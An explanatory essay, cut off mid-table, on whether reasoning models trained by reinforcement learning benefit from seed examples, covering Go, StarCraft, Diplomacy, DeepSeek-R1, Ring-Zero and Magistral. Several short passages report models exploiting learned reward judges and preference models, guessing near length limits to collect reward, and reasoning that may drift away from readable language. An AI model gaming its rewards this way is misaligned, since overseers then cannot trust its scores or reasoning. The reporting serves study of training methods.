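According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but these figures show the reverse. The self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but much better at winning. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that its strategy might be qualitatively different from human play. It still agreed with professionals on about half of all moves. It rediscovered standard corner sequences, then came to prefer a variation that professionals hadn't known. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn early.

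AlphaGo Zero used much more computing than the network trained on human games, although both trained for the same length of time. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. If a game lasts about 200 moves, its searches required more than a trillion network evaluations. The human-trained network didn't play any games during its training.

More importantly for the choice between two starts, the human-trained network never went on to self-play, so the experiment compares self-play with imitation alone. The closest example of a warm start is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed input features, which may explain some or all of its deficit. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games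 didn't limit it to human-level play, even if it made the program weaker.

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh as saying that systems based on reinforcement learning can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaGo Zero was neither a pure reinforcement learning system nor free of human guidance, since its designers supplied the rules and a representation suited to the game. Silver and colleagues had already listed much of this, including the board-shaped input and the fact that rotating a Go position doesn't change its value. The dispute is mostly over the phrase "without human knowledge", because AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples but people who understood Go built it.

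### StarCraft and the strategies that self-play misses

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, over thousands of steps per game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why trial and error works poorly in this game. If a program that has learned to fight with ground units builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it does worse, so training discourages aircraft long before the program could learn to use them well. This is an example of the problem described in the theory of rare strategies, where a better method performs worse until the model has the skills it requires.

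AlphaStar used human games in three ways. It began by imitating them. During reinforcement learning, it paid a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. It also received rewards for following strategies, such as an order of construction, sampled from human games. Vinyals and colleagues added these elements one at a time in a simplified test with a single map and match-up:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
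|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program rated below the weakest computer opponent supplied with StarCraft, which was rated 418. Reinforcement learning after imitation gained only 84 points, while a penalty for departing from human play added 380. So in this game, starting from human games helped far more when training also kept the program close to human play. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the penalty keeps many human strategies in use that training would otherwise discard.

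The full version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, while the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. As with AlphaGo Master, learning from human examples didn't limit the system to the level of the people who supplied them. The test doesn't prove that self-play from scratch can't work for StarCraft, because every run had the same limited budget and a better method of exploration might have succeeded.

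### Diplomacy and the need to fit in with people

Diplomacy provides such a method, along with a problem that exploration can't solve. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, giving secret orders to all their units at once. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, but they still need one another's help. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly.

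In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without using any human games. Random exploration was impractical. In one position, only two of Austria's possible actions would save it, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead took orders that already looked good, changed those of a few neighbouring units, and kept the change if it helped. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. A huge number of possible actions therefore doesn't by itself make human examples necessary.

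The results were different in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of a program against six copies of another, so a player as good as the others would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, in the table, is an earlier program built on human games.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second run of DORA | 7.5% |
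| Second run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program with a human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program with a human start | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA dominated when playing among its own copies but scored below average among programs that played like people. It even did badly among copies of a version trained the same way from a different random seed. Each training run had apparently settled on its own conventions about whom to help and how. Any of these conventions may work when the players share it, but a player who follows a different one from the rest tends to lose.

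In two-player games like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods approach a strategy that, in a balanced game, won't lose on average to any opponent. That guarantee disappears once players need to cooperate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example, because programs that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

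Their program, Diplodocus, plans by maximizing

u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

where u is the expected score, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and λ sets the cost of departing from it. This has the same form as the penalty for leaving the starting model in reinforcement learning for language models, but τ stays fixed at human play throughout training. During training, Diplodocus imagines players with a range of λ values, some nearly human and others more ruthless. When it chooses its own moves it mostly uses a low λ, so it expects human-like play from others without being tied to it.

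In a tournament of 200 games, each played by one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd. The Diplodocus versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, well above DORA's 13%, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

A human start alone did little to close that gap. Against a pool of other programs, DORA scored 13%, a similar program that started from human play scored 15%, and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The program with only a human start drifted away from human play during training. Freezing the part that proposed moves, so that its proposals stayed human-like throughout training, raised the score to 20%. In both StarCraft and Diplomacy, then, reinforcement learning can wear away much of what a human start provides.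 But human play served mainly to widen the search in StarCraft and to match other players' expectations in Diplomacy.

### The bitter lesson and the era of experience

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, makes the general case against relying on human knowledge. He says seventy years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computing power eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing budget were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the rest. Sutton therefore wants developers to build in only the means of discovery: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can". The developers of the language model Ring-Zero have since appealed to this essay.

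It's less clear what the lesson implies for seed examples. Pretraining on human text is a general method that improves with computing power, and after a warm start on a few thousand worked solutions, most of the learning still happens during reinforcement learning. At most, the lesson suggests that the advantage from seeds should shrink as training budgets grow. Expecting a model with seeds to finish behind one without them requires the further claim that early habits persist.

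In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can reproduce human competence but can't produce discoveries that nobody has made. Human ratings are similarly limiting, they say, because a system can't learn a strategy that its raters undervalue. Systems that imitate human thought may also inherit its errors. A machine trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by testing them against the world.

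In this history, however, people corrected the flawed ideas of their time by testing, and they started from those ideas. That supports giving a system long experience with rewards that reflect real outcomes, but it doesn't show that the system should begin without human examples. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program and Silver and Sutton's main example in mathematics, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier self-play systems never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data gave language models their breadth.

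Both men have since founded companies to pursue learning from experience. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. Physics World reported that he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sutton announced his company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants a system that keeps learning as it runs. By that standard, removing the seed examples from a language model's training would be a small change, since pretraining would remain.

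### How far the comparison with language models holds

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but the language models in this debate all start from pretraining on human text. A language model with random weights would write random tokens and almost never answer a question correctly. Because zero RL begins after pretraining, it resembles the first AlphaGo or AlphaGo Master, which imitated people and then learned from reward. A warm start adds a second, more selective round of imitation, and none of the Go experiments tested its effect.

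Go also provides a learning signal that reasoning problems often lack. When a program plays itself, every game has a winner and a loser, even if both sides play at random, and the opponent improves along with the learner. A mathematics problem's difficulty is fixed, so a weak model may fail every attempt, leaving GRPO with nothing to reinforce. AlphaGo Zero's search also gave it a training target for every move, while GRPO has only the final reward. And with at most 362 choices per turn, adding a little noise to the search could get the program to try moves it had neglected.

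The rules and rewards of games have closer equivalents in some areas of reasoning than in others. Formal proof is much like Go, because a proof system checks every step exactly and can run without limit. An ordinary mathematics problem has a reliable final answer, but nothing checks the reasoning, and somebody has to supply the problem. Medical or moral advice seldom has an equivalent of winning.

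A Go program can win with moves that nobody understands, but people often need to read a language model's reasoning, to learn from it or check it for mistakes. The task is therefore partly cooperative, like Diplomacy. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. A model learns the conventions of human language in pretraining, but the Diplomacy program that drifted from the human play it started with suggests that the model may lose them during long training unless something continues to reward them. Silver and Sutton expect that there are more efficient forms of thought than human language, and they acknowledge that moving towards them may make AI systems harder to interpret.

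## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1: one base model, two starts

DeepSeek built two reasoning models on the same pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while R1 was first trained to imitate a few thousand seed examples. DeepSeek also published scores for R1's intermediate versions, so readers can compare the two starts after similar kinds of training. But the comparison is less direct than it looks because DeepSeek made R1's seed examples from solutions that R1-Zero generated.

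### DeepSeek's argument against human examples

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues that, besides having cognitive biases and missing checks, human reasoning traces make training harder to scale when it relies on them. It also argues that human examples "inherently" cap the performance of a model that learns to replicate them, and keep it from exploring better ways of reasoning that people don't use.

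The argument that imitating people caps a model's performance is plausible for a model that only imitates, but much weaker for one that goes on to reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master and AlphaStar both began by imitating human players and went on to beat nearly all of them. The remaining argument is that human reasoning patterns narrow what a model tries during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek calls this a hypothesis in the main text, but in the supplement it claims to demonstrate that SFT "may impede" exploration. Its two runs can't demonstrate this for human solutions, because neither run started from any.

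DeepSeek also claims that its approach surpasses supervised learning on human demonstrations. The closest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model built on the same base, which scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME against R1-Zero's 77.9%. But V3 went through its own SFT and reinforcement learning for general use, so human examples are only one of the training differences that could explain the gap.

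The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025, gave a more practical reason for doing without supervised data: it takes a long time to gather. That version also reported that designing R1's seeds "with human priors" led to better performance than R1-Zero's. DeepSeek has therefore described human influence as both limiting reasoning and helping it.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

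DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek put every training question into a short template describing an assistant that first thinks through the problem "in the mind" and then answers, with tags separating the two. DeepSeek left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy, because it wanted to see which habits would develop without one.

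The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

At each step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had a weight of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The formula for the penalized optimum implies that such a small weight would barely constrain the model even if the reference were never replaced. R1-Zero's learning was therefore limited mainly by which answers it sampled.

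R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Human competitors average 37.8%. On MATH, R1-Zero soon reached 90–95% on the easier problems, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole training run.

Some of this progress came with a change in training conditions. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The supplement also reports counts of ten reflective words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. But answers also grew much longer during training, including the jump at step 8,200,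 so the rising count doesn't establish that the model checked a larger share of its steps.

DeepSeek's best-known example of new behaviour is an "aha moment" from partway through the run. While solving an equation with nested square roots, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. In the published excerpt, the new attempt squares both sides and then proposes squaring them again, as the old one had. The excerpt therefore shows the model deciding to recheck its work, but not finding a new method. The wording is also a human idiom that the model did not learn from the reward.

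DeepSeek had less success with smaller models. Early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the answers grew longer but also repetitive. Reinforcement learning worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 reached only 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. The same base model scored 72.6% after training only to imitate 800,000 examples from a stronger model, which DeepSeek had assembled while developing R1.

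To address the objection that V3-Base had already seen reasoning by other models, DeepSeek later applied zero RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Zero RL can therefore work without text from reasoning models, though worked answers by people or older chat models may still have helped. The model also scored far lower than R1-Zero.

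### How DeepSeek made R1's seed examples

R1's training included two rounds of imitation, although Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) attributes the model to "pure reinforcement learning", a description that fits R1-Zero. For the first round, according to the supplement, DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied questions, and R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each, with enough randomness to make them differ. Programs discarded solutions with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. As outlined earlier, annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model extended that style to more solutions, and people checked the results.

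DeepSeek-V3 did much of the refining. It translated passages in other languages into the language of the question. It also wrote a short solution for the reader to go with each chain of thought, because R1-Zero usually gave only the answer after its reasoning. The prompt for these solutions prohibited adding steps or conclusions missing from the original.

As part of the preparation, DeepSeek also collected 7,655 programming problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder, and had one of its older models write programs to generate test cases for them. It had V3 write very brief reasoning for sums such as 1 + 1, to keep answers to easy questions concise. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on the finished set for two or three passes.

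R1-Zero thus supplied most of the problem-solving, while people mainly shaped the writing style. Human preferences may also have slightly influenced which strategies appeared in the seed examples, because DeepSeek favoured reasoning that began by making sense of the problem and then worked through it in detail, with reflection and verification. The filters may have removed good solutions that were hard to read, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". DeepSeek faults human solutions for a lack of checking, but the seed examples avoided this flaw because DeepSeek deliberately chose ones that included checking.

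The supplement describes the motive as "primarily product-driven". DeepSeek wanted reasoning that appealed to users and stayed in one language. In the January version, DeepSeek also hoped that seeds would steady early training, speed it up and improve the results. Examples are a natural way to teach a readable style because a program can't easily score readability. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, a researcher, Jordan, considers reward-based training imperfectly suited to human reading preferences because they are subjective.

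### Scores at each stage

R1 passed through three intermediate versions. Dev1 is V3-Base trained to imitate the seed examples. Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. For Dev3, DeepSeek returned to V3-Base and trained it on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were correct reasoning samples from Dev2, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. A second round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

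| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
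| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 trails R1-Zero by 19 points on AIME, but that gap doesn't measure damage from the seeds, because Dev1 had only imitated a few thousand examples while R1-Zero had trained with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps. V3-Base, which scored 15.6%, is a better baseline for Dev1. Measured from there, imitating the seeds produced about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero achieved in its whole run, though this was possible only because R1-Zero had already found the solutions.

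Dev2 is a fairer comparison for R1-Zero, since both had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. DeepSeek compared them on 20 benchmarks. Dev2 did better on 11, R1-Zero did better on eight, and they tied on one. R1-Zero led in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, while Dev2 led in programming, following instructions and the quality of its responses to general requests.

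The AIME result is too close to support a conclusion, because a gap of 3.9 points on 30 problems is little more than one problem. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported R1-Zero's score as 71.0% instead of 77.9%, which would put Dev2 ahead.

The best evidence in these runs that the seeded model lost some ability comes from CNMO, the Chinese national high school mathematics olympiad. R1-Zero scored 14 points higher than Dev2, and R1 still trailed R1-Zero by 9 points after all its later training. DeepSeek says the contest took place after V3-Base's training data ends, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the problems. DeepSeek also marks R1-Zero's scores on CNMO and GPQA as statistically significant, but that kind of test applies only to these particular models and doesn't measure how much the scores would change if DeepSeek repeated the training.

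Even before any reinforcement learning, Dev1 beat R1-Zero at competition programming, though it scored lower on two software engineering tests. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, R1-Zero solved 17%, Dev1 23%, Dev2 30% and R1 34%. The extra programming problems among the seeds may explain these differences. If so, Dev2 leads because it had more programming practice, and a cold start with the same extra problems might have matched it.

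The seeds most clearly improved instruction following. V3-Base scored 58.6% on IF-Eval, and R1-Zero's training lowered this to 46.6%, presumably because its rewards didn't depend on following instructions. When V3-Base was instead trained to imitate the seeds, it scored 71.7%, and the next round of reinforcement learning left the score almost unchanged.

R1's final scores reflect much more than its seeds. Dev3 started again from V3-Base, so the seeded model influenced R1 only through the text it wrote for Dev3's training. DeepSeek filtered this text to remove mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code. The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used a learned model of human preferences for only the final 400, because longer use led R1 to exploit that model's flaws. The largest gains at this stage were on tests of general responses such as AlpacaEval, where the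 score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

ARC Prize, an outside foundation, compared R1-Zero with the finished R1 on its benchmark of unfamiliar problems. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 14% using about 11,000 tokens per problem, while R1 scored 15.8% using about 6,000. ARC Prize concluded that models don't need human-labelled examples to reason accurately where answers are easy to verify, but do need them to reason across a wide range of subjects. The similar scores are consistent with the first conclusion, but the second doesn't follow from this test, because R1 had also learned from the 800,000 later examples, and its seed examples were mostly rewritten model output rather than solutions by human experts.

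### Language mixing and the reward against it

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes this to pretraining, which was mostly in those two languages. A reward for correct answers does nothing to discourage switching. The problem varied with the task, since ARC Prize saw little or no incoherence in R1-Zero's work on its puzzles.

When training R1, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*:

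number of words in the target language / total number of words in the chain of thought

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others. A correct answer with reasoning in the wrong language could therefore earn as much as a wrong answer with reasoning in the right one.

Adding the language reward also changes what GRPO learns from questions that the model can't solve. With accuracy alone, a group of four wrong answers produces no advantages. Suppose the four wrong answers are equally well formatted but have language scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the answer that scored 0.9 gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. These advantages are the same size as those in a group with one correct answer out of four, because dividing by the standard deviation removes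 the scale of the rewards. A small lapse in language can therefore produce as strong an update as the difference between right and wrong. The same happens when all the answers in a group are correct.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek's reasoning examples. The reward kept the model's language consistent for about 5,000 steps, while without it the model increasingly mixed languages as reinforcement learning went on. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same with the reward, but accuracy in programming fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

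If the larger model responded to the language reward as the small one did, the reward doesn't explain the differences between R1-Zero and Dev2. In the small model, it didn't affect mathematics performance and made programming performance worse, but Dev2 was weaker than R1-Zero in competition mathematics and stronger in programming. The experiment also showed a limit to what examples can achieve, because even a model that had learned from tidy, single-language reasoning drifted away from it when the reward covered only correctness. The Diplomacy program that started from human examples drifted away from human play in much the same way.

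### From "we" to "I"

The seed examples also shifted how the model refers to itself from "we" to "I", though DeepSeek gives no counts. The difference is a matter of degree, since R1-Zero also used "I" in its "aha moment".

One published sample suggests that the seeded model kept its new first-person voice through reinforcement learning. The sample is a mathematics solution that the model wrote after reinforcement learning, taken from the data for Dev3. It opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and goes on to "Hmm, okay, let me break this down". Nothing in the rewards favoured the first person, so this style most likely came from the seeds. But one chosen example can't establish how common the style was, and DeepSeek had filtered the data for readability.

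DeepSeek extended the style to tasks outside mathematics and programming. For some of these tasks, it asked a model to write reasoning in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, starting by considering who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. Human annotators then checked the results for accuracy.

The sample mathematics solution shows why the supplement warns that this style may win "unwarranted trust". After deriving a correct formula, the model writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", lists its steps again and finds nothing wrong. To a reader, this looks like a careful person having second thoughts. But the model was trained on the seed examples to imitate the appearance of doubt, whether or not the doubt helped in a given solution. A model could learn the phrases without getting better at catching its errors, and the published scores don't show which of these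 it learned.

### What else differed between the runs

Dev2 and R1-Zero differ in more than their seeds:

| | R1-Zero | R1, up to Dev2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | V3-Base | V3-Base after imitating the seeds |
| Rewards | Accuracy and format | Language consistency added |
| Longest answer allowed in training | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 | 32,768 tokens |
| Computing | 101,000 GPU hours | Less than R1's total of 41,000 GPU hours |

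The training length limit could account for some of R1-Zero's lead in mathematics, since its scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit and Dev2 got no such increase. DeepSeek capped test answers at 32,768 tokens, so any benefit came from practice with longer reasoning rather than from longer answers in the test.

Dev2 was trained with less than half as much computing as R1-Zero, so more training might have closed the gap on CNMO. A developer could also see Dev2's results as a success for the warm start, since it came close to R1-Zero on several tests with much less computing. But that saving depends on already having R1-Zero to write the solutions. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours in total to train both models and prepare their examples.

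It isn't clear that the models practised on the same questions either. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. The supplement's table of training data lists about 80,000 reasoning questions. DeepSeek also gives a clip ratio of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, but lists no value for R1-Zero. A ratio of 10 would allow a token's probability to grow to eleven times its previous value before clipping, while the usual limit is a 20% increase. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, by an AI governance researcher who published a critique of the study, calls for mandatory structured documentation of data and independent audits. Better documentation would show whether the questions and settings matched.

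Even with identical settings, one run of each kind wouldn't be enough to distinguish the effect of the different starts from chance. In the Diplomacy experiments, two runs of the same program could settle on incompatible habits because their random seeds differed. DeepSeek hasn't published a full-size repeat of either run.

The runs also leave DeepSeek's main hypothesis untested. To isolate the effect of the human voice, DeepSeek would need to compare R1's seeds with the same solutions in R1-Zero's original wording. To test whether human reasoning limits exploration, it would need to start a third model from solutions people had worked out themselves. All three would still share V3-Base's pretraining, which included a great deal of human reasoning and some answers from OpenAI's models, so the comparison would measure only the effect of adding more human examples. DeepSeek put the cost of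 R1-Zero's training at $202,000. At that price, running each of the three starts three times would cost about $1.8 million.

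## Reports from other developers

DeepSeek's two runs did not show whether other models would get the same results. Several developers have since trained reasoning models with and without seed examples, one of them at a larger scale. A successful run shows that a method can work at that scale, but seldom shows why, because developers usually change the data, rewards, algorithm and length limits along with the starting point, and train the full-size model only once. They are also more likely to publish successful runs than failed ones, so published reports probably make every starting point look more reliable than it is.

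### Ring-Zero: a cold start with a trillion parameters

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied zero RL to two base models from the Ling family, made by the Chinese company Ant Group. One has 104 billion parameters and uses 7.4 billion of them for each token. The other has a trillion and uses 63 billion. Training had four stages:

1. *First reinforcement learning.* The base model practises on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. The limit on answer length starts at about 4,000 tokens and doubles every 800 steps until it reaches 64,000.
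2. *Self-distillation.* The trained model answers each question several times. The researchers keep the shortest correct answer, have the model cut any parts it identifies as redundant, and train the original base model to imitate the results.
3. *Second reinforcement learning.* The new model practises again, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model and with a changed formula that no longer gives long answers extra weight.
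4. *Third reinforcement learning.* The model practises under three different length limits, each with its own instruction, so that users can ask for brief or extended reasoning.

The trillion-parameter model improved through the first three stages:

| After stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| Self-distillation | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
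| Second reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |

HMMT is a university-run mathematics tournament for school students, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers. The last stage slightly lowered the AIME score. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to interference between the three length limits. GPT-5.5, one of the commercial models in their comparison, scored 98.3% on AIME 2026 and 91.4% on IMOAnswerBench.

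Only the 84.2% came from a pure cold start. The second stage returns to the base model and trains it on worked solutions that the model wrote itself, so the run that reached 92.5% was a warm start from those seed examples. Ring-Zero shows that a developer can reach this level without any human-written reasoning. It doesn't show that seed examples are unnecessary, because the 92.5% run used them. It also doesn't show that human-written examples would have held the model back, because Tang and colleagues didn't train a version on them.

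The first stage needed other ways to make rare reasoning steps more common. Tang and colleagues replaced standard clipping with a rule that caps each token's weight at 5 but lets every token keep contributing to the update. In tests on the smaller model, algorithms that amplified rare tokens learned faster but were more likely to collapse. One cause was a small numerical mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model. Without a correction, a test run collapsed within about 800 steps. Training that starts without examples can therefore fail because of an engineering fault unrelated to the lack of examples.

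### What changed with size

The larger model learned faster and scored higher, reaching 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached about 72% after 5,200. The smaller model scored 78.0% on AIME 2026 when trained to imitate solutions from an expert model that had completed the first stage, compared with 65.3% from its own zero RL. DeepSeek had also found that a 32-billion-parameter model gained more from imitating a stronger model than from RL alone.

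The smaller model also needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure its reasoning and check its work, while the larger model did both without one. Tang and colleagues say this confirms Sutton's bitter lesson, that computing power eventually makes human design redundant. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and human design still shaped the larger model's training. The researchers rewarded a fixed answer format and required each answer to end properly, because under a looser rule a model had learned to keep adding garbled text after its solution. When the problems became too varied for a simple matching rule, they used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to judge whether an answer agreed with the reference.

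Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024 early in training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers solutions and then sharpens the model's use of them, which would make both sides of the discovery-or-sharpening dispute partly right. By "discovery" they mean bringing out abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, and they describe the knowledge from pretraining as a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Some of the early rise in pass@1024 could also come from the model learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts.

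### Swearing, joking and giving up

The trillion-parameter model's reasoning included mild profanity, remarks such as "brain fart" and "wing it", and praise for its own ideas, such as "nailed it". Tang and colleagues suggest that these phrases come from internet forums and other informal human writing in the pretraining data. Like R1-Zero's "aha moment", they show that a model trained without seed examples can still sound very human. Seed examples may even make a model sound less human by replacing this mixture of styles with a single tidy one.

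One habit, which the researchers call "context anxiety", has a clearer link to the reward. The model abandons its reasoning and guesses when it nears what it treats as its length limit, since a guess may be right, while an unfinished answer earns nothing. In one example, it has to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. It writes "Given the time I've invested and the ambiguity", decides to make an educated guess, and answers 20. The correct answer is 110, because the diagonal passes through 11 grid points and each of the 55 pairs of those points gives two triangles. The reward is enough to explain this behaviour, even though the phrasing resembles a tired person's.

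The researchers also report that the model learned to try several approaches and compare the results. In their example, a bride draws roses from a basket of ten red and ten white, stepping towards a church for each red rose and away for each white one. The published excerpt begins with the assumption that she must get ten steps ahead to enter, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. It ends with 10/11, the probability that she is ever one step ahead, and a statement of confidence after "multiple approaches". This may well be the intended answer, but the excerpt doesn't show several approaches leading to it.

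To measure readability, Tang and colleagues had a language model compare Ring-Zero's reasoning with that of four other models on 90 AIME problems. It preferred Ring-Zero's reasoning by a wide margin over each of the others. The researchers randomized the order of each pair, but no human readers took part. A language model may favour numbered steps and headings even where a person would struggle to follow the argument. Ring-Zero's reasoning was also less than half as long as the others' on problems that all five models solved, probably partly because the researchers selected short solutions during the self-distillation stage.

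A further test measured how well other models learned from Ring-Zero's reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4% after training on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's solutions, compared with 72.6% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. This makes Ring-Zero's output a good source of seed examples for other models, but the result isn't evidence that people can follow the reasoning.

### Magistral: three ways to train one model

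The French company Mistral made a more direct comparison in *Magistral* (2025), which describes two reasoning models. Mistral trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, by reinforcement learning without any examples of long reasoning, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. Mistral calls this training "from scratch", but it began from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The experiment therefore tested reinforcement learning without initial reasoning examples, but not without earlier instruction training.

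Mistral then trained three versions of a 24-billion-parameter model: one by imitation of Magistral Medium's solutions, one by reinforcement learning alone, and one by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The third became Magistral Small.

| Test | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 65.4% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 55.6% | 51.9% | 62.8% |
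| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 63.4% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.2% | 46.4% | 55.8% |

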